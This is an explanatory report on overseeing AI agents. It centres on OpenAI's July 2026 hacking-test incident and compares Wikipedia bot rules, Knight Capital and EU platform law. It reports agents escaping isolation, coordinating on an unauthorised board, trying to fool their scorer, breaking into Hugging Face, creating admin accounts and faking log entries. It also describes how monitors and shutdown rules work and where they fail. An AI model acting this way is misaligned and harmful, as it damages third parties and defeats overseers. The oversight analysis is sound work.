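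The Yue case is better evidence of agents acting against their owners' wishes, because Yue had no hidden reason to want her email deleted and was trying to stop the deletion. The agent's autonomy was rather mundane, since it had lost an instruction and kept working on the task it still had. If the published account is true, Rathbun's owner did not direct the attack, but also did not supervise the agent closely enough to prevent it. Neither case fits the idea of a person secretly directing the agent, and both can be explained without an agent that has plans of its own.

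Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the people affected, since an agent ordered to harass a stranger does as much damage as one that starts by itself. The difference matters more to whoever has to stop the agent, because an owner who ordered the attack can start another agent the same day with a new name, key and model. A careless owner may switch the agent off when asked, as Rathbun's owner probably did.

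## The agents' message board in OpenAI's July 2026 test

OpenAI had trained the models behind the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It had also started the agents and controlled the systems they ran on, so it could have stopped them as their owner, operator or model provider. However, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents.

### A board that nobody had authorised

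OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

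The agents found a way to leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The board had no posting limits, moderator or accounts to ban because nobody had designed it.

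Most of the agents on the board had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because they had already worked out the secret codes and were wrong to expect the program to check how they had obtained them.

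None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and Cotra of the research non-profit METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning, and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting someone. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the board. In one case, an agent's objection stopped another from emailing a stranger with credentials it had found on a hacked system. But agents that recognised the attack as outside their task usually carried on.

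Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and describe their AI helpers as often unreliable, so their smaller counts are approximate. OpenAI set the limits of their work. They did not assess its safeguards or its response, so the record of who noticed what comes mostly from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give an official start of 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

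### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first note, asking others for a missing file | None on record for two weeks |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team sees the forbidden access and some activity on the board |
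| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace this to ExploitGym and the board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server | Staff open a security incident the next day and have a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours later |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | No alert on record for almost 11 days |
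| 11 July | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37, after 5 hours and 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | Staff block ExploitGym, and OpenAI discloses its role the next day |

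OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the attack on 27 June, two weeks before it began. The security tool had worked, and the on-call staff had correctly identified both the test and the board. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff advised against stopping. One likely reason is that they may have seen the scan as a normal part of the exercise, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

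According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to the July crash did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had found it eight days before the incident opened, but what they learned did not reach the leaders. The leaders therefore treated the crash as a security fault in a server. They closed the known gaps, cancelled the agents' credentials and allowed testing to resume.

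Rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect. The agents had a new board the day after testing resumed. Most of them ran on an internal research model that had gone through part of its training while the old board existed. OpenAI later found that this training had rewarded some unauthorised sharing between agents. Erasing the messages did not undo the effects of that training, just as closing Moltbook did not remove what agents had saved from it.

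### How OpenAI learned of the attack

OpenAI's tools never raised an alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's research systems, an incident the company describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that staff then learned Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same agents, had already done so.

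Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. But by then the agents might have spent several more days inside OpenAI's systems.

The attack had already lost much of its strength on 12 July. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators were gone. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because agents hadn't mentioned a common deadline, but they could not establish why. OpenAI says nobody there knew of the attack yet. If so, the largest interruption before Hugging Face shut the agents out was not an act of oversight.

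### What happened between the alert and the stop

The delay on 19 July was short compared with the weeks before it, but it gave the agents time to act. According to OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took control of a server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the tests, an agent completed its assigned task.

Stopping the tests did not undo these steps. Staff deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after an agent had created it. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The cleanup mattered because agents that had taken no part in the original attack could use what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found keys and code from the earlier activity and used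 them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but staff found and stopped another version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It took this long even though OpenAI controlled every copy. An operator like Moltbook's, which doesn't know where its agents run, could hardly expect to stop them all sooner.

### The 30-minute rule

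In August, OpenAI set out a new procedure that makes it harder to let a suspicious test continue. An AI monitor reads what agents do and their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It looks for signs of deception, cheating, stolen data and attempts to get around security. The procedure then has these steps:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from when it finds a problem.
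2. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment at once.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If staff used both periods in full, agents could continue for an hour after the monitor found a problem, in addition to the time the monitor took to find it.

The biggest change is that, under the new rule, staff who are unsure need a good reason to let a test continue. In June, the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. By contrast with the new rule, agents on the board sometimes went ahead unless another agent objected. Wijk and colleagues describe one that announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and proceeded when none did.

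The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, since the alert was correct and staff could not have shown otherwise. But staff might still have called it a false alarm because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI says it is writing definitions of the behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised contact between agents and attempts to get past security boundaries. Clear definitions would make that mistake less likely.

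On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes the rule covered the alert, which came from an ordinary security tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit only in connection with its AI monitor. It also assumes a pause takes effect at once, but OpenAI is still developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test.

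### Would staff have had a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began when agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have reached staff by 04:38 on 10 July. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to pause the agents, they would have done so more than four hours before an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the board, at 09:41 that day. If OpenAI instead counts the breach from the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's machines, at 16:07 on 11 July, the page could have come after the credentials were shared.

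The timing is plausible because agents had by then been back on the internet for two days and had already broken into a system belonging to another company's customer. Their written reasoning was often frank about going beyond the task. A monitor would also have had many chances to notice, since more than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the main board's first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and these chances were independent, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. The real figure would be higher, because agents running on the same model tend to write similarly and a monitor may overlook them all for the same reason.

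OpenAI says that for its review of past runs, it used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the monitor now in use includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of misconduct. A fairer test would use incidents that nobody had consulted when adjusting the monitor.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every test would have caught this attack too. Wijk and colleagues can't settle this, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

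The records that a monitor reads may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both can be true only if the monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI means other kinds of tampering. The faked parts were obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning usually revealed the faking, so the faked parts probably wouldn't have hidden this attack.

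An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI already had warnings in May and June. The usefulness of the claimed day's warning therefore depends as much on the new duty to pause as on the monitor.

### False alarms and delay

A sensitive monitor catches problems early but also interrupts harmless work. OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. If the alarms all arrived together, a team of five could clear only five before the time limit and would have to pause the other 195 agents without knowing whether anything was wrong.

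Under that load, the 30-minute rule works almost like an automatic shutdown. Staff might also start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly, which would defeat the rule's purpose. The effect depends on how much of the test each alert pauses. Pausing 195 of 20,000 agents is a nuisance, but the test might never finish if every alert paused all of it. Pausing only the flagged agent would leave the others free to read what it had posted.

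A monitor tuned to raise fewer alarms would reduce this work but miss more real problems. AI monitors miss some misconduct in any case, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that agents are behaving well.

Whether to wait for a person depends on how likely the alert is to be right. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *H* the harm that agents would do while staff investigate, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. Stopping at once is better when

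*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If one alert in ten is real, a pause is justified when the harm it could prevent is more than nine times the loss from a needless pause. If half are real, the harm only has to exceed that loss. In an internal test, a pause mainly wastes computing time and delays the results, while the harm can include a break-in at another company, so stopping first makes sense even when most alerts are false. A public forum with thousands of harmless users would lose more from each mistaken pause.

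Agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board, where they were available to hundreds of other agents. The whole attack was slower, taking nearly 13 hours to get from the first command on a Hugging Face machine to wide control over several groups of servers. A pause after half an hour or even an hour would have prevented most of the attack, though not the first leak.

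### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI's August report describes a system, still in development, that would end a test if staff did not respond to its page within a short time. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted a more ambitious company goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

| Arrangement | If staff are unsure about an alert | If nobody responds |
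|---|---|---|
| Staff decide whether to stop, as in June | The test continues | The test continues |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the test | The test continues |
| Planned backup | Staff pause the test | Software ends the test |
| Fully automatic shutdown | Software has already stopped the test | Software has already stopped the test |

The 30-minute rule still depends on people. OpenAI "expects" staff to pause the activity, but if they are asleep or ignore the page, it continues. The planned backup would enforce the pause after giving staff a chance to cancel a false alarm. That seems a sensible compromise for alerts that are often wrong, but there is little reason to wait for staff when the sign of danger is clear, such as an agent connecting to the internet from a test that forbids it.

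An automatic switch must also be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but agents that can switch off a monitor can also prevent the shutdown it is supposed to trigger. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of control, so that breaking into one system does not disable the rest.

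Checking actions before they run can avoid some of the delay. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission. This reviewer can block a risky command or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI had used neither safeguard in the July tests.

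## Wikipedia's bots and automated trading

OpenAI wrote its rule for pausing suspicious tests only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. English Wikipedia and the stock markets have let automated programs act at high speed for much longer, and both have rules about who may run one and who can stop it. Wikipedia mostly relies on undoing mistakes, while markets depend more on limits that apply before a trade, because a completed trade is hard to undo.

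### How a Wikipedia bot gets permission

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each change. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, uses "operator" for the person who runs a bot, but that person's role is the same as that of an agent's owner. To get permission, the owner goes through these steps:

1. The owner, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, files a public request that sets out exactly what the bot will do.
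2. Other editors comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short trial, and the owner checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. If the bot works and editors agree that the task is worth doing, the group approves it. A bureaucrat, a user who can assign rights, then gives the account a "bot" flag.

A Wikipedia bot's approval covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The approval also lapses if neither the bot nor its owner has done anything on the site for two years. This rule is a working example of an idea often discussed on Moltbook in September, that approvals should expire.

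The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes. This gives owners a reason to seek approval, but it also means fewer people see what an approved bot does, which is one reason for the trial. During the trial, the bot must edit slowly enough for people to review its work. Afterwards, the accepted maximum is 20 edits a minute unless the group has agreed to more.

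Bots normally have "Bot" at the end of their names, and each bot's page must identify its owner's account. The owner has to answer questions and repair any damage the bot causes. But many editors use pseudonyms, so the account often doesn't reveal the owner's real name. Identifying the account still works better than identifying the X account behind a Moltbook agent, because a Wikipedia editor in good standing has a public record of edits and a reputation to lose.

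Under the policy, unsupervised bots also shouldn't correct spelling or grammar, because no program can foresee every case where an apparent mistake is intentional, such as a misspelling in a quotation. By that standard, an agent that writes whole articles goes far beyond what Wikipedia would normally approve.

### How editors stop a bot

An editor who notices a minor fault writes to the bot's owner, who isn't supposed to answer through the bot's account. For serious faults, many bots have a stop button. In one common design, the bot reads a particular wiki page before it edits, so anyone who can change that page can switch the bot off. The policy recommends such a switch only in some circumstances. The switch works only if the bot's code checks the page properly.

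Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task. The server then refuses all further edits from the account, whatever the bot's code does. English Wikipedia has several hundred administrators in different time zones, so stopping a faulty bot at night doesn't depend on one person being awake, as it might on a forum with a single human in charge.

Editors can challenge a bot's approval on a public noticeboard, which can lead to a new condition on the bot or the loss of its approval. Owners can also appeal a refusal there, whereas Moltbook has no documented appeals process. The Bot Approvals Group has no power over owners, so complaints about their conduct go through the same dispute process as complaints about any other editor.

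Stricter rules apply to bots that can delete pages or block users. The owner must be an administrator, and if the owner loses administrator rights in a dispute, the bot loses them too. Under the policy, owners should shut such a bot down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Matt Schlicht gave Moltbook's AI moderator similar powers, though he said he had no idea what it was doing.

### ClueBot NG and its error rate

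ClueBot NG has removed vandalism from English Wikipedia since 2010 without prior human approval. It is a machine-learning program trained on edits that people have labelled as vandalism or as constructive. It scores each new edit on how likely it is to be vandalism, and reverts the edit if the score is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developers first pick a maximum false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that they will let the bot wrongly revert. They then test the bot on labelled edits that they did not use for training, and choose the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding the maximum. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the page where the developers describe the bot, the maximum used to be 0.25%, at which the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. The developers later lowered it to 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40%.

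Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. The two settings would then produce these results:

| Maximum false-positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people | Good edits wrongly reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (old setting) | 5,500 | 4,500 | 225 |
| 0.1% (later setting) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 90 |

In this example, the stricter setting spares 135 good edits and leaves 1,500 more acts of vandalism for volunteers to clean up, or about eleven for each good edit spared. That is a reasonable trade if a wrongly accused newcomer may never come back and a volunteer can remove vandalism in seconds.

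The developers also report that the bot can classify over 90% of edits correctly when they tune it for overall accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if one edit in ten were vandalism, a program that never reverted anything would be right 90% of the time.

Wikipedia's bot policy allows a bot to revert vandalism unsupervised only if the community accepts its false-positive rate. Editors can therefore debate that rate before the bot runs and check the bot against it afterwards. Nobody has published an error rate for Moltbook's moderator, so there is no comparable figure to check it against.

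ClueBot NG's edit summaries link to a form for reporting mistakes, and volunteers review the reports. Editors don't have to wait for a review, because a reverted edit stays in the page's public history and anyone can restore it. The bot normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so it usually leaves the edit in place if that person restores it.

Letting people undo a bot's edits helps only if they know they may do so. On Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one editor complained that the bot's warning was harsh and did not make clear that they could reverse its action. They also worried that trying again might make the bot treat them more and more as a vandal. The badly written warning would have been easy to miss in a test that only counted correct decisions. The trial also produced another false alarm, apparently because the program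 did not recognise a colour code, and a developer promised to fix the fault.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

The bot rules rely on owners asking for permission, and in March 2026 editors dealt with an agent whose owner hadn't asked. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how an account of that name created several articles on subjects related to AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on OpenClaw and Claude.

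Editors blocked the agent for lack of approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Gizmodo notes that the block came before Wikipedia adopted its stricter AI rules. The old approval requirement was useful because it let editors stop the agent without first settling whether its articles were good or how autonomous it was.

One editor also tried a kind of kill switch, a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, like the one people posted on MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages. The agent stopped writing. The Wikipedian credits the string, but another editor blocked the account around the same time, which would also have kept it from editing articles. About a week later, an editor used the string again on the talk page, which a blocked account can usually still edit, and the agent kept writing. The editor found evidence that the owner had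 changed the code in between. Because the owner can remove this kind of stop without telling anyone, it can't replace a block.

The agent then accused the editor of harassment and asked others to file a complaint on its behalf, and it lost access to its talk page too. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent complained that it could no longer reply. It also wrote about the dispute on Moltbook. The block kept the agent off Wikipedia, but the site's administrators had no power to stop it from posting elsewhere.

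On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its location by connecting through home internet addresses. It stopped when an administrator blocked it. Both accounts were fairly easy to catch. An agent that edits at a human pace and never discloses that it is an agent is harder to catch, because the older rules on bot-like editing are mainly about high speed or volume.

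Later that month, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, except for translation and for suggestions on an editor's own writing. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Reporters' Lab that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended keeping AI out of direct editing and said he still considered the models' tendency to invent facts "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The ban gives editors clear grounds for removing AI-generated text but doesn't help them recognise it. Since September, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text with traces of a chatbot, but an agent that edits through the API would not see the warning.

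On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, reported that agents it believes OpenAI ran had edited its wikis without approval (Help Net Security, *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests*, 2026). Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other websites.

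The same agents sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's servers, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but had not independently verified a link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Wikipedia's page history lets editors revert bad edits, but it cannot protect the servers or undo an outage.

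A wiki's edit history also depends on people to check it and revert bad edits. OpenAI's agents hijacked a largely dormant German wiki earlier in the year and used it for about two months, an incident that Fortune (2026) compares to the attack on Hugging Face. On a busy wiki, somebody would probably have noticed and reverted the edits much sooner.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a program placed unintended orders and staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. This account comes from an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which explains the failure well and in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

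Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the last days of July, it installed new code on the program's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that opened on 1 August, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

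The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When the function ran again seven years later, it kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that the customer's order had been filled.

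The server turned only 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning.

There had been signs of trouble before and during the trading:

| Time in New York | Warning | Why it didn't stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | 97 automatic emails mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived |
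| From 9:30, when the market opened | Unexplained positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit | Knight hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders |
| From 9:30 | Senior staff see the positions on a monitoring screen | The screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy |

After the emails, Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. The company had no procedure for responding to such an incident once trading had begun, and left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the program kept trading.

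The team then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to send unwanted orders too. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges first would have stopped the losses from growing, and the team could then have looked for the fault without time pressure.

OpenAI's staff also let a suspicious test keep running in June 2026. People who see a fault tend to look for its cause before they stop the system, especially if stopping it would interrupt other customers or colleagues.

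### Limits before the trade and kill functionality

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

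Knight's $2 million limit shows how important it is to connect a limit to something that enforces it. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have grown by almost $2.5 million a second, and an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the program in about a second. The actual growth was surely less even, and the account held other positions too, but even a stop that came a minute late would have prevented most of the loss.

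The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million, in the first case brought under the rule. The rule had been in force since 2011, but it hadn't ensured that Knight's controls worked. It did establish who was responsible, and the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone at Knight had intended harm.

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one faulty program without shutting down the others.

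Article 12 covers only orders that have not yet been executed. In Knight's case, millions of orders had already become trades, and the program would have replaced any pending orders that staff cancelled. Cancelling orders helps only if someone also stops the program that sends them.

Other articles of the regulation fill part of this gap. Article 15 requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. At the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Power Peg without anyone understanding the fault. Article 16 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also test their business-continuity arrangements every year, including how they would shut an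 algorithm down without disrupting the market.

### Trading halts

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in all stocks halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The thresholds are public and the halts are automatic, so no official has to make the decision during a panic. These halts last occurred on four days in March 2020.

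Such a halt would not have stopped Knight. Its program bought some stocks and sold others, so many individual prices moved sharply while the market as a whole barely moved, and the S&P 500 ended the day down about 0.3%. Since 2013, US exchanges have also had price bands for individual stocks. If trading in a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. These bands are better suited to a fault like Knight's, but they pause trading in the stock without stopping the faulty program.

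A halt can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. Traders rushed to sell before the next threshold because they feared being unable to sell later. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system. The thresholds were close together and Chinese shares were already falling, so the episode doesn't show that halts are generally harmful. A spammer on an agent forum who knew the threshold for a halt might likewise post as much as possible before the halt took effect.

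Circuit breakers for agent networks, which some current proposals borrow from these markets, would have the same design problem. A forum-wide count of posts could miss four accounts flooding the comments, and halting the whole forum would also stop thousands of harmless agents. Limits per account and per owner would catch the flood earlier.

### What agent networks could borrow

It would be difficult to approve every Moltbook agent in advance. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 2.92 million registered agents, the work would take about 730 people a full year. Reviewing only the 185,000 or so active agents would take about 46 people. Wikipedia's arrangement suggests a way to reduce the work, which is to let any agent post at a low rate and require approval only for those that want a higher limit.

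A trial is also less informative for an agent than for a traditional bot. ClueBot NG does one thing, so a few hundred trial edits are a good guide to how it will handle the next few hundred. A general-purpose agent may meet conditions that its trial didn't include, as Summer Yue's email agent did in her main inbox. Approving agents for single tasks, as Wikipedia does with bots, would make trials more useful, but agents would lose some of the flexibility people want from them.

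Agent platforms could more easily copy the practice of tying automated activity to a responsible person. Being able to reach the owner, and the owner having something to lose, matter more than knowing their legal name. A platform could ask for a deposit, or let owners earn higher limits through their track record. An owner with many agents should have one combined limit, as a broker's capital limit covers all the orders it sends.

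The duty to have a tested way to halt activity transfers best to agent platforms, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what agents will do. Moltbook's only known forum-wide stop was a response to a security breach. On a quiet day, an operator could easily run a planned drill to see how long it takes to stop a small group of agents and whether any of them keep posting through another route.

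Markets have a licensed gateway, an advantage that agent platforms lack. An exchange accepts orders only from its members, so every order passes through a licensed firm with capital and a legal duty to check it. Agents can join most forums from any computer without going through such a firm. The model provider is the closest equivalent, but owners can switch providers or run an open model at home. A platform could require every agent to connect through an approved company, though this would exclude many hobbyists and make the approved companies powerful.

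It is also harder to decide what a limit should count for posts than for trades. A program can compare trading losses and positions with a threshold because they are sums of money, while the harm in a post depends on what it says and who acts on it. But platforms can count some things that often accompany harm, such as messages to strangers, money spent or near-identical posts.

### Reversibility as a design choice

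Wikipedia can tolerate a bot that makes mistakes because the site's software was designed to keep every version of a page and let ordinary editors restore an old one. This makes undoing vandalism quicker than committing it, so volunteers can keep up.

Trading works differently because the other party to each trade relies on it. After the Knight accident, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to sell the rest of its unwanted positions at a loss, and it needed a $400 million rescue within days. Cancelling all the trades would have saved the company but hurt people who had traded with it in good faith and might already have resold the shares.

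Posts on an agent forum fall between Wikipedia edits and automated trades in how fully they can be undone. The operator can delete a post as easily as a Wikipedia editor can revert a change, but usually too late to stop the first agents from reading and acting on it.

Delaying publication would make more posts reversible. If a forum held each new post for ten minutes, a filter or a person could withdraw it before any other agent read it. The delay would annoy people in a conversation, but it would matter little to an agent that visits every 30 minutes. The operator could also publish a list of withdrawn posts for agents to check on each visit, so they could delete any copies they had saved. The list would be soft guidance, which a manipulated agent might ignore.

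Owners can make similar choices on their own machines. An email agent that can only move messages to a recoverable folder does less damage when it loses an instruction than one that can delete them permanently. For irreversible actions, such as making a payment or emailing a stranger, the owner needs a cap that the software checks before the agent acts, similar to the broker's controls.

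## What the law requires

Securities law requires brokers to control their trading programs, but the EU's main laws on platforms and AI contain no similar duty for the operator of an agent forum. Moltbook doesn't have to be able to halt the whole site, and it may let software make the first decision on every post. It probably has to involve people when an agent's owner in the EU appeals such a decision. US law gives operators more freedom, while official guidance in Singapore and China is mainly for those who build or use agents.

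### Owners have rights, agents don't

The EU regulates forums through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The DSA can apply to companies based elsewhere if their service has a "substantial connection" to the EU, as the lawyers Wright and Machin (2026) explain. A significant number of users in an EU country is enough. Schlicht's start-up might have denied such a connection, but Meta could hardly do so because it runs its European business from Dublin.

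Moltbook fits the DSA's definition of an online platform because it stores users' posts and shows them to the public. Some other AI services are harder to classify. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT was a hybrid of the two. In August, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first standalone AI service that the Commission supervises directly under the DSA, according to MLex. The Commission also designated Reddit, which Moltbook resembles, as a very large platform.

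These designations bring stricter duties and apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. People who only read a forum count towards the total, but Moltbook would still need a very large human audience to reach that threshold.

The DSA gives most of its rights to the "recipient of the service". Article 3, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, defines this as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is a body, such as a company, that can hold its own rights. An agent is neither, so the rights seem to belong to its owner, who uses the forum through the agent.

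The definition also covers people who use a service to look for information, so Moltbook's human observers are recipients. Under Article 16, anyone can report a post they believe is illegal, and the operator has to decide what to do about it, though the law sets no fixed deadline. An observer can therefore start a review of a scam post, but is unlikely to do so before other agents have read it.

### Rules, reasons and appeals

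Article 14 of the DSA requires an operator to explain in its terms and conditions what it restricts and how it moderates, including any use of algorithms and human review. It must also enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. Moltbook put many of its rules in instruction files for agents. These files may meet Article 14's requirement that terms be machine-readable, but the terms must also be clear to people.

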